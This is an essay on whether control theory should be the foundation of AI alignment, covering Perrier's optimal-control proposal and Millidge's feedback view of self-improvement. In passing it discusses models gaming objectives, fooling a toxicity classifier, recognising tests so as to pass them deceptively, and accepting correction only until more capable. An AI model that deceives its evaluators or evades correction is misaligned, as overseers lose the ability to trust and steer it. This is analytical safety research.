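# Whether control theory should be the foundation of AI alignment

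## What control theory is, and what alignment would ask of it

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal by measuring it and correcting it. Engineers use it in autopilots, power stations, oil refineries and household heating. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, including in situations that nobody had in mind when building them. That definition is much looser than anything in control theory, and researchers disagree about whose intentions should count. Some of them nevertheless want to join the two subjects: Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. Whether he is right depends largely on what the theory needs before its guarantees hold, and that takes some acquaintance with its parts. (The phrase "AI control" also names a separate field, the safe use of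 models that may be untrustworthy, which is not the subject here.)

### The parts of a control system

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, begins with a furnace and its thermostat, which illustrate nearly all the basic parts of a control system. The *plant* is the system under control, here the house with its furnace. The *state* of the plant is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine its future behavior. For a crude model of a house, the room temperature is enough; a better model would add the temperature of the walls, which keep giving off heat after the furnace stops. The *control input* is whatever the controller can change, here the gas valve, and the *sensor* is the thermometer inside the thermostat.

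*Disturbances* are influences on the plant that the controller does not choose. For a heated house, they include heat leaking out through the walls and roof, and course notes from the University of Illinois add doors opening and closing and the number of people inside. The *target* is the value or region where the controller tries to keep the plant, and engineers call a single-value target a set-point. In the textbook's example, the air outside is at 50°F and the thermostat is set to 55°F until six in the morning, when it steps up to 65°F. The furnace burns until the room is slightly too warm, shuts off, and relights when the room is slightly too cool, so the temperature cycles around the set-point.

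We also need a *cost function*, a formula for how bad a course of events is, to decide whether two degrees of error for one hour is worse than one degree for three hours, and how much gas is worth burning to avoid either. If the formula adds up the hourly errors, one degree for three hours is worse (3 against 2). If it adds up their squares, two degrees for one hour is worse (4 against 3). Control theory applies only after someone has chosen the formula.

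A control system can also fail because of its sensor. If the thermostat is in a living room near a roaring fire and set to 68°F, a person working in the study may be cold even though the reading is on target. The Pearson chapter also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to "keep that reading below 300°". His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. The textbook's moral is that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control. For alignment, the more useful moral is that the worker did exactly what the instruction required by cooling the sensor instead of the batch.

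### Feedback and its limits

An *open-loop* controller follows a plan fixed in advance, without measuring the result. *Feedback control*, or closed-loop control, chooses each input using fresh measurements. The textbook compares the two using a car's cruise control, ignoring for simplicity the time the car takes to respond. Around 65 mph, one degree of throttle changes the speed by 10 mph, and a 1% uphill slope reduces it by 5 mph. The open-loop controller divides the desired speed by ten and holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees, whatever the speedometer reads. The car therefore goes exactly 65 mph on a flat road but 60 mph on a 1% uphill slope.

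The feedback controller subtracts the measured speed from the desired speed and sets the throttle at ten times the difference. The same slope then slows the car by about 0.05 mph, 101 times less than without feedback. Even on a flat road, the car settles slightly below the desired speed, at 64.4 mph, because the controller opens the throttle only when there is a difference to correct. Feedback also reduces the effect of a designer's mistakes. If the engine responds 10% more weakly than the designer assumed, the open-loop car slows to 58.5 mph, while the car with feedback still does 64.3 mph (own calculation from the textbook's equations).

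Control theory is attractive for alignment in large part because a controller can work well even when its designer has somewhat misdescribed the plant. But feedback can also make things worse. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online summary of a textbook chapter by Åström and Murray, lists two drawbacks of feedback: it can make a system unstable, and it carries noise from the sensor into the plant. The summary describes a system as *stable* if bounded disturbances give bounded errors.

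A feedback loop can become unstable even though every correction goes in the right direction, if the corrections are too large. Suppose only the corrections change the error. A controller that subtracts half the error at each step takes an error of 1 to 0.5, then 0.25. One that subtracts two and a half times the error takes it to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4 (own calculation). The squeal of a public-address system with the volume too high is also a feedback loop becoming unstable. The Astronomer Royal George Airy encountered this instability when he used a speed governor to turn his telescopes steadily against the rotation of the earth, and reported in 1840 that the machine "became perfectly wild".

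Two further properties limit what any controller can achieve. A system is *controllable* if the available inputs can bring its state to where the designer wants it. One furnace that feeds two identical rooms through the same duct cannot hold one at 60°F and the other at 70°F. In practice, the inputs also need enough range, so a furnace has to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year. A system is *observable* if its state can be worked out from the measurements. A record of the living-room temperature over several hours may be enough to calculate the temperature of the study if heat passes between the two rooms in a known way, but no record, however long, will help if no heat passes between them.

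### An optimal control problem, worked through

*Optimal control* means choosing inputs that minimise a stated cost function, given a model of the plant. The smallest interesting case has one variable. Let x(t) be the error at step t and u(t) the correction, with

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t),

and let the cost be the sum of x² + u² over all steps from now on. The u² is there because effort is rarely free. As Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, points out, small errors and small inputs usually compete, since a large input can drive the error to zero fast.

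The trick is to work with the lowest total cost that any controller could achieve starting from an error of x. For problems of this form that lowest cost is always some number P times x². Nobody knows P at the outset, but there is an equation for it, because the best cost from here must equal the cost of the present step plus the best cost from wherever the step leads:

Px² = the minimum over u of [ x² + u² + P(x + u)² ].

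Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −P/(1+P) · x. Putting that back into the equation and cancelling x² leaves P = 1 + P/(1+P), or

P² − P − 1 = 0.

This is the one-variable form of the *Riccati equation*. Its positive root is P = 1.618, and the negative root is ruled out because a sum of squares cannot be negative. The best correction is therefore u = −0.618x, and engineers call the 0.618 the *gain*. An error of 1 falls to 0.382, then to 0.146, then to 0.056, and the total cost is 1.618. The total would be 2 if the whole error were removed in one step, and 1.667 if it were halved at every step (own calculations).

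Stanford University's *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator* (2009), a set of lecture slides, derives the equation for any number of variables. The plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and the cost function weights errors by Q and effort by R. The example above sets A, B, Q and R to 1. The optimal controller for the same plant changes with the weights. Raising R to 10 lowers the gain to 0.27, and reducing R to 0.1 raises the gain to 0.92 (own calculations).

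The slides also contain two cautionary cases. In the first, the error doubles at every step and the input has no effect on it (B = 0), so the cost is infinite whatever the controller does. In the second, the error also doubles and the input does affect it, but the cost function penalizes only effort (Q = 0). The optimal policy, correctly computed, is then to do nothing while the error grows without limit. An optimal controller is guaranteed to be stable only if the inputs can move the whole state and the cost function depends on the whole state, and alignment researchers have good reason to worry about the cost function.

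### When the state is hidden or the model is wrong

So far the controller has read the error exactly. Most real systems have only noisy measurements of part of the state, and the *Kalman filter*, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, uses these to estimate the whole state. At each step the filter predicts the state from the model of the plant, then moves this estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. It moves the estimate further when the measurement is more reliable relative to the prediction. If the model predicts 65°F, the thermometer shows 67°F and both are equally uncertain, the estimate becomes 66°F; with a poor thermometer it would stay nearer 65°F. When the plant is linear (effects are proportional to causes, and add up) and the noise follows a bell curve, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

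The *separation principle* is that, in certain cases, a controller designed for exact readings still works when it is given estimates. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost like the one above, an engineer can get an optimal controller by building the best possible filter, working out the gain of 0.618 separately, and applying the gain to the estimate as if it were the true state. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the result to much more general kinds of noise, but only for linear plants. The principle fails in general for nonlinear plants. One reason is that it may be worth choosing an input for what it reveals about the state, which a controller that treats its estimate as the truth will never do.

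An optimal controller is also optimal only for the designer's model of the plant. Control theorists have known since the late 1970s that a loop combining the optimal gain with the optimal filter can become unstable if the model is even slightly wrong about how strongly the input acts. In *robust control*, which developed around that time, the designer sets bounds on how wrong the model may be, then looks for inputs that work for every plant within those bounds.

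In the one-variable example, suppose the true effect of a correction is b times its effect in the model. The controller with gain 0.618 then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.618b at each step, and the error dies away for any b between 0 and about 3.2 (own calculation), which is a wide margin. But if b is negative, corrections push the wrong way and the same controller makes the error grow without limit. A robust guarantee holds only within its bounds, and the bounds have to come from knowledge of the plant.

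### From Wiener to the language model

The idea of applying control theory to thinking machines is as old as the machines. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Norbert Wiener, who was setting up a laboratory at MIT in the 1940s when he saw the importance of a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They had shown that networks of very simple artificial neurons could in principle compute anything a general-purpose computer can, and Wiener invited them to work with him. In 1948 he formalized the new field of cybernetics, with feedback as the basic mechanism of every self-regulating system, whether animal or machine. AI became a separate discipline after the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, but the two fields met again in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Optimization,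 Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) treats reinforcement learning and optimal control as two perspectives on the same mathematics, including functions like Px² above, with the difference that optimal control starts from a model of the plant and reinforcement learning from experience. This connection does not imply that guarantees proved for linear plants carry over to a language model.

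A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, combines them using *weights* set by training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. The numbers passed between layers are called *activations*. In many modern networks, a layer adds a change to the list instead of replacing it. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, point out that such a network resembles a plant that evolves through time, with layers as time steps and weights as the control input. Training then amounts to designing an open-loop controller.

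Developers train the model in stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust its weights over enormous amounts of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people judge samples of the model's output, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first network's weights to favour outputs that the reward model scores highly. Nosrati and colleagues describe this as feedback control, in which the model is the plant, people's judgements are the measurements, and reinforcement learning is the controller. This is compatible with the open-loop picture, which applies while the model processes a single text and its weights are fixed, whereas the feedback changes the weights from one training update to the next. The feedback description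 also slightly overstates people's role, since most updates use the reward model's score rather than a person's judgement.

When somebody uses the finished model, the *prompt* (the developer's instructions together with the user's text) goes in, activations pass through the layers, and the program picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Somebody who wanted to steer such a system could do so at several places:

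| Place | What one can change | What one can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the choice of text, the size of updates, the architecture | prediction error on text held back from training |
| RLHF | the reward model, the weights | human ratings, reward scores, test results |
| Prompt | instructions, examples, added documents | the content of requests |
| Activations | the numbers in a layer while the model runs (activation steering) | the same numbers |
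| Output | which answers to block, rewrite or draw again | classifier scores, human review |

Developers can intervene in many places and record every activation, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. A thermostat measures temperature, and its target is also a temperature. A language model has billions of weights, and no instrument can measure whether an answer was honest or merely looked honest to the person who rated it. Perrier himself describes the states involved in training and internal representation as high-dimensional and only partially observable. The plant, meaning the system to be controlled, could be the model, the training process, or the model together with the people who use it. In the last case, the human raters are part of both the sensor and the system it measures.

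## The case for formal optimal control as the foundation

Much of what AI developers do to make their systems behave is already control in the engineer's sense. They slow down processors that run hot, shrink the training updates when learning becomes unstable, and block answers that a classifier scores as harmful. Perrier's position paper starts from this fact. He argues that if people are going to steer AI systems anyway, they should use the mathematics that engineers developed for steering and know which part of the system each correction acts on. He wants to ground existing alignment methods in a formal theory, not abandon them, partly because he expects governments and regulators to need assurances before they can rely on AI.

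### Two faults in alignment research

Perrier finds two faults in alignment research. One, which he calls the *formalisation problem*, is that much of it consists of observations about particular models. For example, a team attacks a model with hostile prompts, retrains it, and measures how many fewer attacks succeed. Other researchers learn little from this about other models, or about whether a method tested on a different model with different prompts is better.

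In the cruise control example, by comparison, feedback made the effect of a hill 101 times smaller. That factor is one plus the product of the car's response to the throttle and the controller's response to an error (1 + 10 × 10). Before anybody drives a heavier car that gains only 5 mph per degree of throttle, the engineer can calculate that the factor will be 51 (own calculation).

Control theorists have obtained at least one result of this general kind about language models, which Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that carry a separate list of activations for each token and mix the lists in their layers. The mixing resembles a *consensus algorithm*, the sort of rule that lets a group of robots agree on a direction by each repeatedly adjusting towards the others. For simplified transformers, theorists proved that the lists converge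 to the same value as the number of layers grows. Researchers then tested this on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, using 100 random prompts of 200 tokens each. To imitate extra layers, they fed the output of the last layer back into the first. The lists converged in every version of the experiment, even when the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones. When Rodríguez Abella and colleagues passed the opening sentence of their own article through GPT-2 XL four times, the output was the word "The" repeated.

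This is a fact about a whole family of networks, which is what Perrier asks for. But it concerns networks run well past their normal depth, and it has no direct bearing on whether a model does what people want.

Perrier's other complaint is the *coordination problem*. Alignment researchers work on everything from training data to government policy, but they have no shared account of where in a system each intervention acts or how the interventions affect one another. For example, an interpretable network might make it easier to build a good reward model, and careless handling of training data could defeat a sophisticated safety filter. Without a common scheme, he argues, people will combine interventions ad hoc, with unpredictable consequences.

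*The CASE Framework* (2026), on how companies should govern AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), makes a similar complaint. It surveys five bodies of literature and concludes that each governs one scale of agency and largely leaves out the others. But control theory is one of the five, and it covers only individual agents. The survey therefore supports Perrier's diagnosis better than his remedy, which requires control theory to cover the other scales too. The survey also includes a small example of what he has in mind. In one line of work, engineers assign each feedback loop to a separate language-model agent, which is given the variable it controls and the set-point. When two agents conflict, the one ranked higher in a fixed order of priority prevails, without negotiation.

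### Six gaps and the tools for them

Perrier lists six gaps in current alignment work and names tools from control theory for each. He claims that these tools can help with many of the gaps, not that they can close them. Some of his suggestions are much more convincing than others.

Perrier begins with the lack of formal guarantees. In *red teaming*, people attack a model to find failures. If 1,000 attacks fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would succeed (own calculation), but this applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 1,000. To cover a wider range, he proposes stability analysis, robust control and *reachability analysis*, which means working out every state the controlled system could reach and checking that none is unsafe.

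In the one-variable plant, a gain of 0.618 multiplies the error by 0.382 at each step. If each step also adds a disturbance of at most 1 in either direction, an error that starts within 1.618 of zero can never leave that range, because 0.382 × 1.618 + 1 = 1.618 (own calculation). No amount of testing could prove this. Such a guarantee requires an equation for the plant, a limit on the disturbances and a definition of the unsafe states. The developer of a language model has the network's equations, but has no agreed definition of "unsafe" in terms of the numbers inside the network, and little idea of the worst thing a user might type.

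Models also behave unexpectedly on inputs unlike their training data, and sometimes acquire abilities that nobody trained for. For these problems Perrier recommends robust control, which he describes as aiming to preserve performance even under "unmodelled dynamics or unforeseen inputs". That description is generous, because someone has to set bounds on the uncertainty in advance, and so must foresee the range of cases, if not each particular one. Robust control might well help with new inputs that differ from old ones by a limited and measurable amount. It is harder to apply to a wholly new ability, because nobody knows how wide to set the bounds.

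The next gap is *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what the designer meant. Perrier's suggestion is to model the system and its objective more precisely, and to write constraints and uncertainty into the cost function. The difference between a constraint and a penalty matters here. If a developer merely subtracts points for toxic text, an optimiser will produce some toxic text whenever it gains enough points for helpfulness in return. If the developer requires the toxicity score to stay below a threshold, no amount of helpfulness can buy an exception. This is a real improvement on a single combined score. But the constraint still applies to the score, and a model that fools the toxicity classifier satisfies it perfectly. (To the wider objection, that any measure goes bad once it becomes a target, Perrier replies with methods designed for adversarial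 conditions.)

Perrier also hopes to make better use of scarce human supervision. People cannot rate everything a model writes, and developers increasingly leave some of the judging to other models. He suggests adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts itself as it learns about the plant, and estimation methods such as the Kalman filter. Suppose an automated judge has an average squared error of 4 and a human rater has one of 1. The filter would give the human score four times the weight of the automated one, and the combined estimate would have an average squared error of 0.8, a fifth less than the human alone (own calculation). This works only if the two judges' errors are independent and average out to zero. A judge trained on human ratings may well share the raters' mistakes, and the filter would then underestimate the error in its combined estimate.

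For interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, Perrier wants to treat the network's activations as a plant and design interventions "that have predictable and verifiable effects on behaviour". This is probably his most practical suggestion, because control engineers already calculate how strong an intervention should be, and Nosrati and colleagues regard this as a central unsolved problem in steering language models. Researchers commonly fix the strength in advance, find it too weak to correct errors or strong enough to damage the output, and search for a better value by inefficient trial and error.

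The last gap is deception. Perrier proposes using game theory and *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs, which model decisions made without seeing the true state. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state and revises it as evidence comes in. Say that a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is deceptive, and has a test that catches 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 0.4%. But if a deceptive model can recognise the test and behave exactly like an honest one, a pass is no evidence and the probability stays at 1% (own calculations). The game theory is meant to deal with this by treating the model as a player that adapts its behaviour to the test. The mathematics shows why such a test is worthless, but it does not supply a better one.

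### High probability instead of certainty

Perrier thinks that alignment researchers have neglected *stochastic optimal control* in particular, which is optimal control for plants with random behaviour. The controller minimises the average cost over all the courses of events that chance might produce, or keeps the probability of a bad outcome below some limit.

He contrasts this with some proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which rely on formal logic to prove that a system will obey its specification. Such proofs are strong as long as their assumptions hold. But training uses randomly chosen batches of data, and a language model usually draws its next token at random from the probabilities it computes. For systems like these, he argues, a bound that holds with high probability may be more practical than an absolute guarantee. Stochastic control is also his main answer to people who think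 formal methods are infeasible for AI, because it offers a way to work with a system without describing it exactly.

In the one-variable plant, the error could never leave its range as long as no disturbance could exceed 1. If the disturbances instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no controller can keep the error within any fixed limit forever, because a bell curve has no largest value. With the same gain of 0.618, however, the error will in the long run be larger than 3 in only about one step in 180 (own calculation). With no controller, the typical error would keep growing. A reasonable engineer would therefore be glad to have this guarantee, even though it is weaker than the first.

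Still, the good average outcomes and high-probability bounds that Perrier mentions together are different demands, and neither is obviously what one wants for a dangerous system. Suppose controller A always leaves an error of 1, while controller B leaves no error except once in 10,000 steps, when the error is 50. The average squared error is 1 for A and 0.25 for B (own calculation), so B is better on average. B also satisfies a rule that the error may exceed 10 at most once in 1,000 steps. But if an error of 50 means losing the plant, A is plainly the better choice, and the designer has to put that preference into the cost function by hand.

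Scale also matters, because a bound of one failure per million answers allows a thousand failures in a billion. Such bounds also assume that disturbances come from a known distribution, but an attacker will search for the rare input on which the model fails. For that case, Perrier turns to robust and game-theoretic methods, which plan for the worst disturbance instead of the average one.

### The Alignment Control Stack

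To deal with the coordination problem, Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers and lists what one can measure and adjust in each. He also distinguishes four kinds of control: preventive controls stop an unwanted event from happening, detective controls detect it, corrective controls repair the damage, and directive controls guide the system towards a desired result. The table condenses his lists.

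| Layer | What one can measure | What one can adjust | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | voltage, temperature, power use, memory errors | voltage and clock speed, allocation of jobs, error-correcting memory | prevents, corrects |
| 2. System software | processor load, memory use, logs of what programs request | quotas, priorities, sandboxes that wall a program off | prevents, detects |
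| 3. AI framework (the software that runs and trains networks) | speed of operations, memory use, size of training updates | caps on the size of updates, coordination between machines | none named |
| 4. Model architecture | number of weights, depth, computation per answer | type and arrangement of layers, removal of unimportant weights | prevents |
| 5. Training process | error on training data and on held-back data | choice of data, training objective, size of updates, when to stop | directs, prevents |
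| 6. Behavioural output | accuracy, toxicity scores, resistance to attack | filters, confidence thresholds, referral to a person | detects, corrects |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | quality of explanations, effect of changing internal parts | activation steering, disabling components, editing weights | detects, corrects, sometimes prevents |
| 8. Preference and reward | accuracy of the reward model, human preferences, red-team results | reward model, RLHF, written principles, safety classifiers | directs, prevents, corrects |
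| 9. Multi-agent and social | rates of cooperation, flow of information between agents | incentives, rules of communication, sanctions | none named |
| 10. Societal impact | jobs, inequality, public trust, serious incidents, energy use | laws, standards, audits, public education | directs, prevents, detects |

Perrier assigns no kind of control to layers 3 and 9, though by his definitions a cap on the size of updates is preventive and an incentive for agents to cooperate is directive.

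The difficulty changes from the lower layers to the higher ones. In layers 1 to 4, engineers mostly have familiar methods for familiar quantities. Layers 5 to 7 contain what the model has learned. From layer 8 upwards, technical controls mix with human institutions, and Perrier accepts that control theory must work there alongside the economics of incentives and the theory of collective choice. He describes the controls in layer 10 as mainly actions by people and governments, with few direct technical controls on the AI system itself.

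Activation steering has a clear place in layer 7. Prompting has no layer of its own and is not listed among the control methods of any other layer, which is strange because most users can change only the prompt. The closest fit is layer 6, where Perrier writes the model's output as a random draw that depends on the weights and the input. The prompt is that input, but he treats it as given rather than as something a controller might choose. A prompt containing rules of conduct could also go in layer 8, next to the written principles of *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model uses a list of rules to criticise and revise its own answers. Nosrati and colleagues, by contrast, count prompting, activation steering and weight editing as the three main ways to control a language model. They classify prompting as open-loop control.

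The layers are sorted by several different principles, which is a more serious problem than the lack of a row for prompts, since that would be easy to add. Some layers are parts of a machine, such as the hardware, while layer 7 is a way of studying the machine and layer 8 is a purpose that people pursue with it. RLHF is in layer 8, but it works by changing the weights, which are the state of layer 5. Perrier notes that one layer influences the other. But an engineer who wanted to know whether RLHF might undo the effect of carefully chosen training data would do better with a list sorted by what each method changes, where RLHF and data selection would both appear under "weights".

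Perrier compares his scheme to the layered design of computer networks, which lets people write a web page without knowing whether it will travel by cable or radio. For AI, he wants the controller at each layer to guarantee something specific to the layer above, such as a range that a quantity will stay within, or a limit on how often it will leave that range. A heating engineer can guarantee that a room will stay within two degrees of the set-point, and its occupants can rely on that without understanding furnaces. It is much harder to say what the training layer could guarantee, because developers learn much of what a model does by testing it after training.

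### What "foundation" could mean

People who call control theory a foundation for alignment could mean at least three things. They might want a *common language*, in which researchers describe each method by its plant, state, control input, sensor and target. This is a weak requirement, because researchers can name human ratings as the sensor without knowing how accurate the ratings are.

They might instead want a *method of design*, a procedure that takes a model of the plant and a cost function and returns a controller, as the Riccati equation returned the gain of 0.618. Somebody has to supply the model and the cost function.

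In the most ambitious sense, a foundation is a *source of guarantees*, providing theorems that hold for the systems people use. To rely on such a theorem, the designer also needs good evidence that the real system stays within its assumptions.

Perrier argues that optimal control would provide a common mathematical language for comparing interventions, a way to design controllers layer by layer, and stronger safety guarantees than current methods can give. He demonstrates mostly the common language. His table of ten layers shows that the vocabulary of measurement and control can describe a memory chip, a training run and a regulator, and it puts dozens of existing techniques into one scheme. The description is loose in the upper layers, because calling a law a control input does not provide an equation for how inequality responds to it.

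Perrier's proposal is only a sketch of a design method. He matches branches of control theory to layers. For decisions made before a model is in use, for example, he recommends dynamic programming (working backwards from future costs, as in the derivation of the Riccati equation). For monitoring the model's output, he suggests *model predictive control*, in which the controller plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. He also works through a small two-layer model and sets up the equations of a game between two AI systems, but in both cases he assumes the equations and doesn't fit them to a real model. The two examples show only what few people doubted, that the procedure can be written down for AI.

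He offers no guarantee for a real system. Such a guarantee would depend on two things he lists as future research: formal models of AI agents that are both faithful and simple enough to use, and a way to get from theoretical guarantees to practical methods for the largest models. His fallback claim is more modest and easier to defend. He argues that even where a layer is hard to treat formally, control theory can help estimate how uncertain one's control over it is, and risk assessors could use that estimate.

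A mathematical theory can begin as a language for describing systems and become a method for designing them. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys a case where this happened. A differential equation describes how a quantity changes from moment to moment, and computers usually solve one in small steps. Researchers noticed that a *residual network*, where each layer adds a change to the numbers it receives, performs the same arithmetic as the simplest of these step-by-step methods. They then found that several other network designs, which engineers had arrived at by intuition, resembled more refined solution methods. Later they used solution methods to design new networks. One of these, LM-ResNet, uses a two-step method, and Zhao and colleagues report that it performed strongly in tests.

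That is a foundation for building networks, and Zhao and colleagues do not present it as one for alignment. A network can be stable and well understood while pursuing the wrong objective. But the history suggests that an alignment method derived from control theory would most strengthen Perrier's case if it beat its rivals on a real model. The best candidate that Nosrati and colleagues describe is LiSeCo, which calculates the smallest change to a model's activations that will keep them in a region defined as safe. It comes with a proof, though the proof depends on how well researchers have defined the region.

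### How far other control researchers agree

In 2026 control researchers published several surveys and proposals on the same ground. They share much of Perrier's enthusiasm and make smaller claims.

Nosrati and colleagues come closest to his position. They call control theory essential for understanding and regulating language models and for deploying them safely in engineering. They too complain that work on the subject is fragmented and lacks a unified framework. But they write that control with hard constraints and verifiable guarantees "remains largely unrealized". Prompting gives no guarantee of stability. The known results on controllability are mostly theoretical and leave out behaviour such as step-by-step reasoning. Closed-loop methods that act on activations rely on approximations that hold only locally, so nobody can yet say much about safety over a long interaction.

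Rodríguez Abella and colleagues devote most of their article to how networks work and what they can compute. They discuss alignment among research directions they describe as recent and exploratory. In their view, one can treat alignment as keeping the network out of an unsafe region or making it follow a desired path. Either way, someone must specify the region or the path before the control problem begins. They also observe that several alignment methods already use feedback without calling it that, which fits Perrier's point that developers practise control without the theory.

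*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent's memory, learning and use of tools as parts of one feedback loop. The framework offers somewhat more than a common language, since it includes a running measure of how far the loop is from instability. The paper leaves more complete guarantees to future work, including the conditions under which an agent could change its own parameters or objectives without making the loop unstable. Alignment researchers worry about agents that revise their objectives in this way.

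*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes a science of "agent cybernetics", states more explicitly than the others that its contribution to safety and alignment is "architectural" and not a theory of values. In its account of RLHF, the reward model regulates the language model, so the accuracy and coverage of the reward model limit how well aligned the result can be. The paper concludes that developers would gain more from improving the reward model than from putting the same effort into a larger language model. This analysis shows how control theory can help developers choose which part of the loop to work on, even without a theorem, though it leaves open what the reward model should reward.

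Nosrati and colleagues ask whether researchers should treat alignment solely as a long-term control problem. Classical control aims at permanent regulation, and they worry that this could build in rigid assumptions that become less suitable as models grow more capable. They mention trust-based proposals as an alternative, in which controls are temporary and AI systems gradually gain autonomy, but note that these ideas are still largely conceptual.

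## The case for continual correction instead of exact initial values

Perrier wants control theory to cover everything from memory chips to legislation. A narrower case for control theory concerns only AI systems that keep changing after their developers have aligned them. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, argues that aligning such a system once, at the start, is not enough, however carefully it is done. RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. A model that keeps learning while people use it raises the same problem in a milder form.

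### A rocket without thrusters

Millidge imagines a world where engineers have never thought of feedback control. To reach Mars, they try to point a rocket in exactly the right direction and let it coast once the booster burns out. But turbulence and small variations in thrust alter the angle, and over the distance to Mars a tiny error becomes a miss of millions of kilometres. Physicists there conclude that space travel is impossible, which is true of the only method they have considered. Real spacecraft keep measuring their course and correct it with thrusters, so engineers don't have to work out the launch angle to a billionth of a degree.

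Millidge thinks much of alignment theory makes the physicists' mistake by assuming that people must give a system exactly the right values before self-improvement begins, and then hope those values survive. He agrees that this is hopeless, since acceptable values are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and nobody knows what self-improvement would do to them. But if developers can measure how the values are shifting and correct them, they can start with values that are good but not exactly right.

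Millidge claims three advantages for feedback, one of which is that the starting point matters much less. It still matters somewhat, since thrusters can't save a rocket launched straight at the ground. He thinks some existing models, such as Anthropic's Claude, may already be close enough to the target for correction to work. Much of the case depends on this impression, which is not based on measurement.

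Feedback also works with a poor model of the system being controlled, as the cruise control example showed. Millidge adds that even a complicated system behaves roughly like a linear one near its target, so simple methods can control it, and as long as they succeed, the system stays where simple methods work. This argument is sound if each round of improvement changes the system a little, but it doesn't show that simple methods would still work after a single round that changes it a lot.

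The remaining advantage is that a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat works without a model of air currents. A *PID controller*, which reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change, can balance a pole on a moving cart. Hunger and thirst steer animals with large brains fairly well. Millidge infers that comparatively dumb systems might control a superintelligent one. I find this the least convincing of the three advantages because an intelligent system, unlike a pole, can look for weaknesses in its controller. Some humans, for example, take drugs to suppress their appetite.

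### What the loop would need

Millidge is clear that the argument works only if developers can build the loop, and he names four things they would need.

Developers need *sensors*: evaluations, red teaming and interpretability tools that cover most of the ways a system could become misaligned and run quickly and often. In principle developers can observe almost everything, since they hold the weights, the activations and the code, but he writes that full observability in practice will probably require large advances in interpretability.

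Developers need *actuators*, the engineer's word for whatever applies the control input. Further training, activation steering and editing the weights are all candidates. Together, the actuators must be able to move the model in every direction it might drift. Millidge's minimum standard is that turning up a dial marked "go left" should move the system left, and turning it further should move it further left. Developers don't need an exact formula for how far it moves.

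They also need a *target*, with a mathematical definition of how far the system is from it, and *short delays* between a change in the system, its detection and the correction. Millidge sees an advantage over ordinary engineering on delay, because developers can stop a computer while they think, whereas a rocket keeps moving. He therefore proposes pausing after each round of improvement to test and correct the system before continuing. He expects a mostly aligned system to want the pause, or at least not to fight it, and if a round takes weeks or months, people have time to take part. He is not proposing to halt AI development, which he considers very unlikely given the money going into it.

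Commenters on the post objected that nobody knows the dynamics of self-improvement, that there is no measurable target, and that the first system might already have the wrong goals and accept correction only until it becomes more capable.

### Thirty rounds of drift

A small calculation makes it easier to see which of the four requirements can fail, and how badly. (The growth rate is invented, and all the figures are own calculations.) Let x(t) be the misalignment after t rounds of self-improvement, treated as a single number, which real misalignment is not. Suppose that each round makes it 20% worse:

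x(t+1) = 1.2x(t).

A misalignment of 0.01 then grows to 2.4 after 30 rounds. To end at no more than 0.01, it would have to start at about 0.00004, which is a small example of the launch-angle problem.

Now let the developers measure the misalignment after each round and subtract half of what they measure:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.5x(t) = 0.7x(t).

The misalignment shrinks by 30% a round, so even if it starts at 1, a hundred times worse than before, it falls below 0.01 within 13 rounds. The developers also don't need to know that the growth rate is 20%, because the same correction works for any rate below 50%. So far, Millidge is right about both the starting point and the model of the plant.

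Suppose, however, that the measurement is d rounds old when the developers act on it:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.5x(t−d).

To see whether the misalignment dies away, we look for solutions that multiply by a fixed number z each round. Putting these into the equation gives

z^(d+1) − 1.2z^d + 0.5 = 0,

and the loop is stable only if every solution z has a size below 1. Some solutions are complex numbers, which means that the misalignment swings from one side of the target to the other.

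| Age of the measurement | Size of the largest z | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.70 | shrinks by 30% a round |
| One round | 0.71 | swings, shrinking by 29% a round |
| Two rounds | 0.97 | swings, shrinking by 3% a round |
| Three rounds | 1.06 | swings, growing by 6% a round |

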